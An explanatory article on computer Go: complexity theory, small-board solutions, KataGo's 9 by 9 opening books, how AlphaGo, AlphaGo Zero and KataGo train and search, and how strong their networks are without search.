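Superko makes Go harder to solve because the legal moves depend on the history of the game. A solver can't simply reuse a result when another game reaches the same position, so it may have to distinguish more situations than there are positions. Randall and colleagues note that an earlier solver took 14.8 seconds to solve the 4 by 4 board under Japanese-style ko rules and 1.1 hours under a form of superko. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (2026) reports that one proof for a board of a single row of 12 points took 1.53 billion steps but covered only 163,000 distinct positions.

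### Theorems about ever larger boards

Complexity theory describes how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size. For Go, the problem is to decide who wins from a given position on an n by n board. David Lichtenstein and Michael Sipser proved in 1980 that this problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. Most computer scientists expect PSPACE-hard problems to take more time than any fixed power of the input's size, but nobody has proved it.

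John Michael Robson proved a stronger result in 1983 for Japanese rules, which have only the simple ko rule and so allow longer cycles. Under these rules Go is EXPTIME-complete, so any method that works for all positions must, in the worst cases, take time that grows exponentially with the size of the board.

According to the survey *Playing Games with Algorithms*, Lichtenstein and Sipser's result also holds for other rule sets, but Robson's proof relies on the Japanese ko rule. With superko, a program may have to keep track of an exponentially long history, and the survey gives exponential memory (EXPSPACE) as the upper limit. Robson asked whether superko Go is that hard. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History is Complete for Exponential Space* (2026), where "Chinese rules" means superko, states in its title that it is, for a version of the problem that includes a compactly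 described game history.

None of these theorems settles the 19 by 19 game. They describe how difficulty grows as n increases, while a single board has finitely many positions and a fixed answer. A program that printed that answer would solve the game instantly, but nobody knows what the answer is. The theorems also concern the hardest positions on each board, which are constructed for the proofs, and the empty board may be much easier. Hex is PSPACE-complete too, yet a short argument shows who wins from the empty board.

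### The boards that people have solved

Van der Werf, van den Herik and Uiterwijk (2003), in *Solving Go on small boards*, solved the empty square boards up to 5 by 5 with a program called MIGOS. On 5 by 5 Black can take the entire board. The computation took 2.7 hours, and van der Werf and Winands later cut it to under 15 minutes. With their improved version they solved most rectangular boards of up to 30 points, and they found that human analysts had often been wrong:

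| Board | Black's winning margin, according to human analysts | Proven margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 7 | 5 | 21 |
| 4 × 6 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 × 7 | 4 | 28 |
| 5 × 6 | 0 or 2 | 4 |

On the 4 by 7 board the analysts had missed a single key move, Black's fourth, without which White can live.

These results don't use superko. Randall and colleagues were the first to solve 5 by 5 under positional superko, the version that ignores whose turn it is, and Black still wins the whole board. On the 3 by 10 board, Van der Werf and Winands proved that Black wins by at least 6 points, but two months of search did not give them an upper limit. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* puts the margin at 8 points under that rule. It also finds that superko changes the result on 4 by 7.

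In 2009 van der Werf and Winands expected someone to solve the 6 by 6 board within five years, though they warned that their estimate of the computing time could be too low by a factor of 100. In 2024 *Solving 7x7 Killall-Go with Seki Database*, by Tsai, Wei and colleagues, still gave 5 by 6 as the largest fully solved board.

Killall-Go is a variant in which Black starts with two stones and has to kill everything White plays. White wins if one of its groups lives, including in seki. Many experts believe that White wins on a 7 by 7 board, but the published proofs cover only selected openings. *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (2023), for example, solves 16 three-move openings, using a neural network to predict how much work a proof will take.

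Tsai and colleagues sped up this solver by adding a table of 254,342 seki patterns. Without the table, the solver did not detect that White was safe until White's group became pass-alive or Black mistakenly played inside the seki, which might happen only much deeper in the search. With the table, it took 482 seconds to solve an opening that it had previously failed to solve in a day.

Another way to save work is to prove that only part of the board matters. If White can make a living group in one corner, the same proof may apply regardless of the stones elsewhere. In *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) solved 10,000 positions repeatedly, each time excluding certain points from the proof. This shrank the region that mattered from an average of 26.5 of the board's 49 points to 22.8. Smaller regions match more positions, so the solver can reuse each result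 more often.

### KataGo's opening books

The 9 by 9 board has about 10^38 positions, far more than these solvers can handle. The best evidence about perfect play on this board comes from two opening books, which are large trees of opening moves with an evaluation for each position. One book uses Tromp–Taylor rules and the other uses Japanese-like rules.

According to KataGo's page on the books, the program chooses a position in the tree, searches for the best move and adds the result to the book. It then bans that move and searches the remaining ones, which makes it study moves it would otherwise have examined only briefly. This has exposed many mistakes. For 9 by 9 it used up to 500,000 visits at a time. A visit is one pass of the search, which usually evaluates one new position.

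A first attempt in early 2023 failed because KataGo's ordinary network wasn't good enough at 9 by 9. The developer then trained a special network for about three months, starting many of its games from positions that KataGo was known to misjudge. According to the release notes for KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, the special network was up to 200 Elo stronger on this board than the ordinary networks in some tests, but it probably has blind spots of its own.

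KataGo's 9x9 opening books suggest that perfect play gives Black a win by 7 points under area scoring, so a komi of 7 would produce a tie. An update in February 2026 made the books about 70% larger. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most openings thought to be draws remained so, and that no major opening was known to have been refuted. This is strong evidence for the books' main conclusions, because the extra search included many moves that the earlier books had rated too high or too low.

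KataGo's opening books are not a proof, and its developer doesn't claim that they are. A proof would have to answer every legal move by the other side, however bad, and follow each line to a certain result. The books contain millions of positions, a tiny fraction of the number a proof would need, and their lines end in a neural network's estimates. Even at the second move of the game, some evaluations are far from a clear win, loss or draw. The 2026 update also changed some evaluations deeper in the tree from winning to losing.

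An evaluation can also stay the same through much more searching and still be wrong. On the 3 by 7 board, van der Werf and Winands' program found a 5-point win for Black when it looked 23 moves ahead. The result didn't change until the program looked 39 moves ahead and found that Black could capture everything and win by 21.

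## How did AlphaGo combine learned judgement with search?

AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions, and a tree search to check those suggestions by looking ahead. DeepMind, the London company that built the program, took the search from earlier Go programs. Those programs had no good way of judging a position, so they played random games from it and counted the wins.

### Why chess methods failed in Go

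Deep Blue's evaluation function had 8,150 adjustable numbers, which IBM's engineers set by hand with advice from grandmasters, according to Igami's *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017). Evaluating a Go position can't start from a count of material, and Igami writes that even professionals can't say exactly what makes a position good.

Looking ahead is also harder in Go than in chess. A Go player has about 250 possible moves each turn, so there are about 15.6 million ways to play the next three moves, compared with about 43,000 in chess.

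### Random playouts

A finished game of Go, however, is easy to score, and from 2006 programmers used this fact to judge unfinished positions. The program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, records who won, and repeats. Each such game is called a playout. If Black wins 540 of 1,000 playouts, the program scores the position as 0.54 for Black, with a typical random error of 1.6 percentage points. The method needs almost no knowledge of Go beyond a ban on filling one's own eyes. Without that ban, the random players would keep killing their own living groups.

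But the opponent in these games also moves at random. Suppose Black threatens a large group and White has 200 legal replies, only one of which saves it. A random White misses that reply 199 times out of 200, so the threat looks excellent even if the correct reply leaves Black worse off than before. Running more playouts doesn't help, because the average converges on the wrong value.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) fixes this by recording the results of playouts in a tree of their first few moves. It then steers later playouts towards moves that have done well for the player making them. White wins more often after the saving reply, so most playouts soon go through that reply, and the average for Black's threat drops. With enough playouts, the averages approach the minimax values. The search also has to return to moves it has rarely tried, since a good move may have lost its first playout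 by bad luck.

Go programs had been weak amateurs for decades before a breakthrough that Silver and colleagues date to around 2007. They say progress stalled again fairly soon afterwards. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo*, the best programs reached about amateur 5-dan level. These programs beat professionals only with a head start. Zen won in 2012 with handicaps of five and four stones, and Crazy Stone won in 2013 with four.

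### A policy network trained on human games

AlphaGo's policy network learned from about 160,000 games that strong players had played on the KGS server. For each position in those games, the network had to predict the move the player chose. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, report that after training on 30 million moves it was right 57% of the time, when the previous record was 44%. (Later programs did without human games altogether.)

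A network that fails to predict 43% of human moves can still be very useful, because many positions have several good moves and the search only needs a short list. Igami reports that the human move was among the network's top five almost 90% of the time. Keeping five moves out of 250 would cut the 15.6 million ways of playing the next three moves to 125. But if the list misses one human move in ten, the chance that it includes three in a row is about 0.9^3, or 73%. A program that deleted all the other moves would often delete one that mattered. AlphaGo instead keeps every move and tries the unlikely ones later.

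DeepMind then made a copy of this network and trained the copy to win instead of to imitate. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training made the winner's moves a little more likely in similar positions and the loser's moves a little less likely. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), DeepMind varied the opponents to keep the training stable.

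According to course slides from the University of Toronto, this took a day on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), and the final version won 80% of its games against the original. That is a lead of about 240 points on the Elo scale. Silver and Hassabis write that the improved network, without any search, could beat leading Go programs that built enormous search trees.

Igami points out that beating one opponent doesn't prove a strategy is better against all others. Playing many earlier versions reduces the risk of learning to beat only one opponent, but those versions all descend from the same network and may well share its weaknesses.

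### A value network and fast playouts

The self-play policy network also helped produce the training data for the value network. DeepMind generated 30 million games. According to the University of Toronto slides, the human-trained network played the opening up to a randomly chosen point, the computer made one completely random move, and the self-play network finished the game for both sides. From each game, DeepMind kept only the position right after the random move and the final result. Training the value network on these positions took a week on 50 GPUs.

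The training set kept only one position from each game, out of about 200, because consecutive positions differ by a single stone and share the same result. A network trained on all of them can score well by memorising the games and who won them, which doesn't help it in a new game. The KGS games, for example, contain some 30 million positions but only 160,000 results.

The value network learns to predict who would win if the self-play policy network played both sides from the current position, which is not always the side that is actually winning. If the policy network fails to find some way of capturing a group, it fails for both colours, so the training games will rarely show that the group was in danger.

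AlphaGo also kept the playouts as a separate estimate. Running the policy network at every move of a playout would have been too slow, so a much simpler formula chose the moves. According to Igami, it matched the human choice only about a quarter of the time, but that is far more often than random play would.

To evaluate a position, AlphaGo mixed the two estimates:

`V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z`

Here v is the value network's estimate of the chance of winning and z is the result of a playout, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. According to *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017), DeepMind set λ to 0.5, which gives both equal weight. If the value network returns 0.70, the position scores 0.85 when the playout ends in a win and 0.35 when it ends in a loss. Individual scores vary widely, but the search averages many of them.

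### The search, step by step

AlphaGo's search starts with the current position and repeats four steps until it runs out of time:

1. **Selection.** Move down the tree from the current position, at each point taking the move with the highest score, until the path leaves the part of the tree already built.
2. **Expansion.** Add a new position to the tree. The human-trained policy network gives each legal move there a probability, P.
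3. **Evaluation.** Run the value network on the new position, play one fast playout from it, and mix the results.
4. **Backup.** Go back up the path. For each move on it, add 1 to the number of visits, N, and update the average result, Q.

Q always measures how good a move is for the player making it, so the search looks for White's best replies as well as Black's best moves. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

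The score in the selection step is

`score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)`

where the total counts the visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Q measures how well the move has done so far. The rest is a bonus, which is large for moves that the policy network favours and shrinks as the search visits them.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits, divided among three moves:

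| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 70 | 0.52 | 0.5 × 10 / 71 = 0.070 | 0.590 |
| B | 0.30 | 29 | 0.50 | 0.3 × 10 / 30 = 0.100 | 0.600 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 × 10 / 2 = 0.050 | 0.550 |

The next visit goes to B. A has a higher average and a higher probability, but the search has already visited it 70 times, so its bonus has shrunk. C has the same average as B and far fewer visits, but its low probability keeps its score down. If the averages stayed as they are, C would not get its second visit until the search had made about 200 visits in total.

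A move with a low P therefore gets few visits, but it isn't ruled out, because P is never exactly zero and the bonus of a neglected move keeps growing. If the move looks excellent on its first visit, it gets a high Q and more visits right away. Had C's single visit returned 0.90, its score would have been 0.95 and the search would have gone straight back to it. A Go programmer was therefore overstating the problem when he or she worried, in a mailing-list thread called *mini-max with Policy and Value network*, that such a search is "100% blind" to anything the policy network misses. The search can still overlook a strong move if P is low and the first evaluation doesn't show the move's strength either, because it may take many visits to discover why the move works, and the move gets hardly any.

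### Which parts mattered

DeepMind also tested AlphaGo's policy network, value network and playouts separately and in various combinations. The version with all three was the strongest. Igami suggests that different methods make different errors, which partly cancel. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent, averaging them cuts the typical error by about 30%.

The value network and the playouts probably don't make fully independent errors, but they do go wrong in different ways. The network judges the whole board at once and may miss a tactical detail, while a playout carries out the captures but plays badly.

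The self-play policy network won 80% of its games against the human-trained one, yet AlphaGo's search worked better with the human-trained one. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), a review of DeepMind's game programs, offers a likely reason: human players choose a range of promising moves, while training to win concentrates on a single best move. Under the selection rule, that concentration would hurt the search. If one move has a P of 0.95, all the others share the remaining 0.05, so the search is unlikely to explore them enough to reveal that the favourite is a mistake. For training the value network, however, games by the self-play network gave the better result.

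According to Silver and Hassabis, AlphaGo running on a single machine won 499 of 500 games against the best other programs. That record implies a lead of about 1,080 Elo points, but this estimate is very rough because it depends on a single loss.

### Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

AlphaGo won five games against Fan Hui behind closed doors in London in October 2015. Fan was a 2-dan professional, well below the world's best. Silver and Hassabis report that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did in its games against Kasparov. The later version that played Lee Sedol examined about 100,000 moves a second, compared with 100 million for Deep Blue, according to Okun's report on a talk by Silver in 2017.

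Lee was a much harder opponent, a 9-dan professional with 18 world titles. He and AlphaGo played five games in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016, under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5 points and two hours of thinking time each, plus overtime. The winner would receive a million dollars.

*AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) describes each game of AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee. AlphaGo won the first three. In the third, Lee started a huge ko fight that would decide the game, and lost it. Lee won the fourth game, and AlphaGo won the fifth after 280 moves, despite what looked like an early mistake.

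### Move 37

In the second game, professional commentators at first thought AlphaGo's move 37, counting both players' moves, was a mistake. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where it had to be for AlphaGo to win. Google estimated the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000.

If the policy network gave the move that probability, the search must have led AlphaGo to play it anyway. With c at 1, an unvisited move with a P of 0.0001 gets a bonus of only 0.01 after 10,000 visits to other moves, but 0.1 after a million. At the speed Okun reports, AlphaGo could reach a million in about ten seconds if each move it studied counted as a visit. Once the search had tried the move and found good results, a high Q would have kept the search returning to it.

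The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* asks whether the search could just as easily have never sampled the move. With that many visits, the search seems unlikely to miss a move in the current position. It is much more likely to miss one in a position several moves deeper in the tree, which gets only a small share of the visits.

### Move 78

In the fourth game Lee, playing White, was behind when he played move 78, a stone in the middle of AlphaGo's territory. Google put the chance of this move being played, too, at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind, explained on Twitter that the value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, according to WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016). The estimate fell sharply only at move 87. Lee won after 180 moves.

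According to Wikipedia's summary, AlphaGo team member Aja Huang later explained that AlphaGo had not rated Lee's move as likely, so when Lee played it, the policy network did not guide the search to the right continuation. This fits the selection rule, since a search that hardly visits a move provides little information about how to answer it.

But a low probability for move 78 can't fully explain the error. Once the stone was on the board, AlphaGo no longer had to predict it, yet the value network still estimated about a 70% chance of winning from a position that was getting worse. The policy network could also have given too little weight to the correct reply at move 79. For the error to last until move 87, though, the search must have kept missing Lee's best continuations, or the value network must have misjudged the resulting positions, or both.

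Lee's move might not have won against correct play. Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional who commentated on the match, reviewed the game afterwards and became convinced that the move didn't work (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). KataGo's computer review of the game also shows AlphaGo comfortably ahead after move 78 (AI Sensei, 2020, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)*). Lee won because he had found a position that AlphaGo misjudged.

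AlphaGo then made things worse with several pointless threats, including move 87. SmartGo's *Wishful thinking* traces these to the way the search averages results. Suppose a threat leaves Black with a 40% chance of winning if White answers it correctly, and 95% if White ignores it. If a tenth of the visits go to replies that ignore it, the average is 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 95%, or 45.5%. A quiet move that really gives Black 43% then looks worse than the threat. Minimax would have scored the threat at 40%, because it counts only White's best reply.

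According to a forum user called wineandgolover in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, Huang told an audience in Leiden in June 2016 that the problem was solved and that AlphaGo now found the right answer to move 78. The report is second-hand, and finding the right answer in one position wouldn't show that AlphaGo could handle similar ones.

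## How did later programs learn from their own games alone?

In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that started from random play and trained without any human games. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) presents the program's simplicity as the main surprise, since DeepMind gave it the rules of Go but no advice on how to play well.

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network where AlphaGo had two. Given a board position, the network returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. DeepMind found that merging the networks made the move predictions slightly worse but the estimates of the winner better, and the program gained around 600 Elo points overall. AlphaGo Zero also uses no random or fast playouts, so its search evaluates each position it adds to the tree with the network's estimate alone.

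### Learning from the search

Training repeats four steps:

1. The program plays against itself, running a tree search with the current network before each move.
2. For each position, it stores the share of visits that each move received. After the game it also stores who won.
3. A training program adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the visit shares and its estimates come closer to the results.
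4. The adjusted network goes back to step 1.

This works because the search usually picks better moves than the network does on its own. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the search finds that the first move loses a group. The search might give 20% of its visits to the first move, 75% to the second and 5% to the third. After training on enough examples like this, the network gives the second move the highest probability before any search, and the next search can spend its visits looking further ahead from that move.

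At first the network's outputs are meaningless, so the search is hardly better than random play. But the rules give an exact score for every finished game, so the network can first learn to judge positions close to the end. A search that starts a few moves earlier can then reach positions the network judges accurately, which improves the moves the search chooses. Over many rounds the improvement spreads back towards the opening.

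### The loss function

The training program works by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the stored targets. For one position, AlphaGo Zero's loss is

`loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(m) × log p(m) + c × ‖θ‖²`

In the first term, z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if they lost, and v is the network's estimate of z, between −1 and 1. If the player to move wins 60% of games from similar positions, the average z is 0.2, and v = 0.2 gives the smallest average error. Some error remains because each game ends in 1 or −1.

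The second term is a sum over all legal moves m, where π(m) is the share of the search's visits that went to m and p(m) is the network's probability for m. In the three-move example, this term is 1.12. If the network's probabilities matched the visit shares exactly, it would be 0.69, the lowest value possible for those shares.

In the last term, θ stands for all the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant. The term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the network to memorise particular games.

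### Policy iteration, with approximations

A policy is a rule for choosing moves. Policy iteration alternates between working out how well the current policy does from each position and changing the policy to prefer moves that lead to better positions. AlphaGo Zero uses game results for the first step and search for the second.

If a program could store an exact value for every position, policy iteration would always reach perfect play in any game that must end. The first round would correct every position with at most one move left, the next round those with at most two, and so on back to the start. This would take far too much memory and time for Go.

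AlphaGo Zero approximates both parts, so the guarantee no longer holds. Its network learns from a few million games and has to generalise to all other positions. Its search examines a tiny part of the game tree and sometimes selects a worse move than the network's first choice.

As in AlphaGo's training games, both sides in self-play share the network's blind spots, so the stored results can support a mistake. More self-play won't correct it unless one side happens to try the right attack and follow it up properly.

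Beating the previous version doesn't prove progress towards perfect play either. According to the release notes for KataGo's special 9 by 9 network, top programs often beat each other in a circle on that board (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), depending on which openings each happens to play correctly.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero's first main run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games, with 1,600 search visits per move. DeepMind used 64 GPUs to adjust the network. AlphaGo Zero then beat the original AlphaGo by 100 games to 0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). The version it beat, which had defeated Lee Sedol, ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Zero ran on four.

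Computer scientist Satinder Singh, quoted by Axios, concluded that programs that learn only from their own games can do much better than those that rely on human expertise. The 100–0 score alone isn't enough to show this, because DeepMind had also changed the network's design. DeepMind ran a better test by training a network of the new design on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

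DeepMind then trained a network twice as deep for 40 days, on 29 million games. It played 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a stronger version of AlphaGo whose training had started from human games, and won 89, a lead of about 360 Elo points.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind described in full in 2018, uses the same loop for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind removed the parts that depended on Go. AlphaGo Zero had rotated and mirrored each board to get eight training examples from one, which doesn't work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction. AlphaZero's value output also had to allow for draws. AlphaZero always used the latest network for self-play, whereas AlphaGo Zero had switched to a new network only after it won 55% of 400 test games.

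In a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won about 91% of its games against Elmo, a leading shogi program, and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. Stockfish's evaluation function came from decades of work on chess programs, so these results suggest that the self-play loop works outside Go, at least for board games with exact rules and a clear result.

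### Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

DeepMind published the method but released neither the code nor the trained networks, so others had to repeat the training. The programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto started Leela Zero, a public project in which volunteers' computers played the training games over several years. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on its own hardware.

Training these programs took enormous computing power. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that ELF OpenGo used 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks, or 74 years of work for a single GPU. AlphaZero's main run for Go used 5,000 TPUs for several days, or about 41 TPU-years. David Wu, who worked at the trading firm Jane Street, wrote KataGo to find out how much of this computing power was necessary.

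### How KataGo saved computation

KataGo keeps the AlphaZero loop and starts from random play, but Wu began with a small network and moved to larger ones during training. The networks grew from 6 blocks of layers to 20 and gained more channels (the separate values a layer computes for each point). By Wu's rough formula, evaluating a position with the smallest network took about 1/24 as much computation as with the largest. Wu also changed the loop in several ways.

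**Playout cap randomisation.** In Wu's paper, a "playout" is a visit of the tree search, not a random game. The network's two outputs benefit from different numbers of visits per move. The value output benefits from many quick games, even if the moves are slightly worse, because each game gives only one result. The policy output needs long searches, because a short search rarely departs from what the policy already predicts and so gives it little new to learn.

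KataGo ran a full search on a random quarter of its turns and a fast search on the rest. At first, full searches used 600 visits and fast ones 100; these later rose to 1,000 and 200. Only the positions with a full search went into the training data. The fast searches let KataGo finish each game with less computation.

With games of 200 moves and a budget of 12 million visits, searching every move with 600 visits yields 100 games and 20,000 positions for training the policy. KataGo's mixture averages 225 visits per move, which yields about 267 games and 13,300 such positions. The mixture therefore yields 2.7 times as many game results but a third fewer policy examples.

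**Forced playouts and policy target pruning.** To discover unexpected moves during self-play, both AlphaZero and KataGo mix random noise into the move probabilities at the current position. Wu noticed that this often failed. A good move might get one visit, look bad at first glance, and never get another. KataGo therefore gives every move it has tried a minimum number of visits:

`minimum = √(2 × P × total visits)`

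A move with a probability P of 3% after the noise gets at least √36 = 6 visits once the search has made 600. Most such moves are bad, and in AlphaZero's loop the network would learn to copy the wasted visits. So before storing the visit shares, KataGo subtracts the forced visits, except any the search would have made anyway because the move turned out well. It also removes any move left with a single visit. The search can then explore more widely without training the network to prefer bad moves, and later searches waste fewer visits on them.

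**Global pooling.** KataGo's network was convolutional, so most of its layers computed a point's new values from that point and its immediate neighbours. Information therefore travelled one point per layer. In the 6-block network it could travel only 14 points, too few to cross a 19 by 19 board. The bigger networks could cover that distance, but only over many layers.

Some of KataGo's layers calculate the average and the maximum of certain values over the whole board and feed them back to every point. This helps in ko fights, where the right local move may depend on a threat in the opposite corner. It may also help the network choose simple moves when it is ahead and complicated ones when it is behind, as strong players do.

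**Ownership and score targets.** AlphaZero's network learns only who won each game. If a player lost because the network misjudged one corner, the result doesn't show where the error was, and the network may need many games to locate it. KataGo's network also has to predict who will own each point at the end and the final score margin. If it predicted that Black would own the corner and White ended up with it, the error appears at exactly those points, so training can correct it directly. Each finished game provides 361 training targets for ownership, compared with one for the winner.

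Wu also trained the network to predict the opponent's next move, which takes little extra compute. The search never uses this prediction, but learning to make it improves what the network learns about the position. KataGo also receives some facts that AlphaZero would have to work out, such as how many liberties each group has, which areas are pass-alive, and which stones an opponent can capture in a ladder, a chain of forced moves that can run across the board. KataGo therefore has more built-in knowledge of Go than AlphaGo Zero, though it still learns without human games.

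### What each change was worth

Wu measured the effects by removing one component at a time and training for about two days. The table gives the Elo rating after the same amount of self-play computation. The last column shows how much longer training took to reach a given rating without that component.

| Component removed | Elo | Training time compared with full version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | 1.00 |
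| Forced playouts and pruning | 1,276 | 1.25 |
| Prediction of the opponent's move | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Playout cap randomisation | 1,242 | 1.37 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1,168 | 1.55 |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60 |
| Ownership and score targets | 1,139 | 1.65 |

Multiplying the factors gives a speed-up of about 9.1 times, assuming the gains are independent. Wu suspects the true speed-up was larger, because several of the gains were still growing when the two-day runs ended. The experiments show that every component helped early in training, but not how much each contributed to the final network after 19 days.

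*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) independently tested KataGo's techniques in Go-Exploit, a different variant of AlphaZero. Playout cap randomisation helped Go-Exploit learn more from the same amount of data, as did forced playouts and pruning. The paper calls this evidence "not definitive", but it suggests that the gains don't depend on the rest of KataGo's code.

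KataGo's full training run produced 4.2 million games in 19 days on about 27 GPUs. It used 1.4 GPU-years of computation, roughly a fiftieth of what ELF OpenGo needed, and KataGo ended up stronger. It won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo when both programs used 1,600 visits per move, and 254 of 400 when both had 7.5 seconds per move. These results correspond to leads of about 69 and 96 Elo points, each with an uncertainty of nearly 40 points either way.

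The product of 9.1 leaves more than a fivefold saving unexplained. Wu attributes some of the remainder to differences in infrastructure and implementation, but didn't have the thousands of processors needed to check. The saving compared with Leela Zero was about tenfold, but that estimate is less certain because some of Leela Zero's training data was no longer available.

### KataGo since 2020

Wu continued with a longer run, which ended in June 2020. Besides its main networks, that run produced a 15-block network that almost matched ELF OpenGo's final 20-block one, according to KataGo's training history. A public run started from there in November 2020 on volunteers' GPUs. By autumn 2026, it had 106 million games from 1,520 contributors, according to KataGo's training site, about 25 times as many as the 19-day run. Some of these games start from positions that attackers had used to beat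 KataGo.

KataGo's networks grew for a while, and in January 2022 the run switched its self-play to a 60-block network. A year later, the project's *New Neural Net Architecture!* introduced an 18-block network with a more efficient arrangement of layers. It was about as strong as the 60-block networks and ran much faster on many machines. A 28-block network of this type followed in May 2024.

KataGo's search also improved. Since March 2022, it has recognised when different sequences of moves lead to the same position, so it can search that position once and use the result for all of them. The KataGo project reports that this added between zero and nearly 100 Elo points, depending on the hardware and thinking time.

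Better training methods also brought gains without new games. In March 2026 a contributor called hzy released a strong 28-block network trained mostly on the project's existing data with a new optimiser (the procedure that uses errors to adjust the weights). In May, KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* added support for an optimiser called Muon, which "trains a lot faster" than KataGo's earlier ones. In early July the strongest reliably rated network on KataGo's site was still a 40-block convolutional network.

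KataGo then adopted transformers, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer layer can directly combine information from any two points, however far apart, and the network calculates from the position how much each point should influence another. Version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first official version of KataGo that could play using transformers. After version 1.18 made them faster and fixed some rules problems in generating training data, the public run began switching its self-play to transformers in late August.

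KataGo's site describes the new networks as "stronger and more efficient than all the prior models", and by autumn its strongest reliably rated network was a transformer. The site's ratings come from more than two million test games, but both sides get the same number of visits, which favours large, slow networks. The developer estimates that doubling a network's speed adds roughly 150 to 250 Elo points. A network that takes twice as long per visit therefore needs a lead of that size at equal visits to be as strong at equal time.

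The ratings might also be slightly too high because KataGo's networks play only each other. The site uses a variety of opponents to limit the effect of circular results like those on the 9 by 9 board.

The website *Adversarial policies in Go* describes an earlier transformer Go program that fell just short of superhuman strength even with 32,768 visits per move, and still lost to the attack that had beaten KataGo. KataGo's transformers are newer and may have room to improve. On 15 September 2026 the developer reported that training problems had probably kept them weaker than they should be, and that experiments with fixes were under way.

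## How can a program examine so few positions and still play well?

Training a Go program takes an enormous number of games, but the finished program examines very few positions when it plays. AlphaGo Zero makes 100 of the moves in a 200-move game. At 1,600 visits per move, its search adds at most 160,000 positions, about one in every 10^165 legal positions.

KataGo searched more than that in July 2026, when it played the Korean champion Shin Jin-seo. According to the Korea JoongAng Daily, it could reportedly weigh 26,000 variations within its 20-second time limit. KataGo made half of the 290 moves in the second game. If a variation means a visit, and KataGo reached the full number on every move, it made 145 × 26,000, or about 3.8 million, visits in that game. That is still about one visit for every 5 × 10^163 positions.

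The number of different positions is lower, because a search often returns to positions it has already evaluated. KataGo's developer told Wang and colleagues that storing and reusing these evaluations typically reduces the computation a search needs by 20% to 50%.

Even including its training games, AlphaGo Zero examined only a tiny fraction of Go's positions. At 200 moves per game, the 4.9 million games of its three-day run took about 1.6 × 10^12 visits, or one for every 10^158 positions. Almost every position it meets after the opening is therefore new to it.

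### The network without search

A program can also play without searching, by choosing the move its network gives the highest probability. DeepMind rated AlphaGo Zero's network on its own at 3,055 Elo, slightly below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui. With search, the version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for three days reached about 4,500. The two AlphaGo Zero ratings belong to different networks, so the gap of roughly 1,450 points is only approximate. With a gap of that size, the network would win about one in 4,000 games against the full program.

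In their main text, Wang and colleagues call KataGo's 2022 network without search "competitive with top professionals" in one place and compare it to a top-100 European player in another. Their appendix supports the more modest description. It rates the network at about 2,738, the level of a weak professional, while the world's best player then had 3,845 on the same scale. At those ratings, the best player would lose to the network about one game in 590.

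The estimate of 2,738 comes from a chain of comparisons:

1. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, with 80,000 visits per move, had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. Wang and colleagues assume it would beat the world's best player at least 90% of the time, and rate it at 4,245.
2. A later version of ELF OpenGo was about 150 points stronger, which gives 4,395. The best network from the original KataGo paper was about as strong as that version, so they give it the same rating at 80,000 visits.
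3. Cutting that KataGo network's search to 1,600 visits costs it about 834 points.
4. The 2022 network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against the older network at 1,600 visits, which puts it another 823 points lower.

The assumption in the first step is the weakest part. Wang and colleagues note that winning 20 games out of 20 shows only that the win rate is at least about 83%, at 95% confidence. Using 83% instead would lower the final estimate by about 120 points. The calculation also depends on Elo differences adding up across opponents, which they don't always do in Go.

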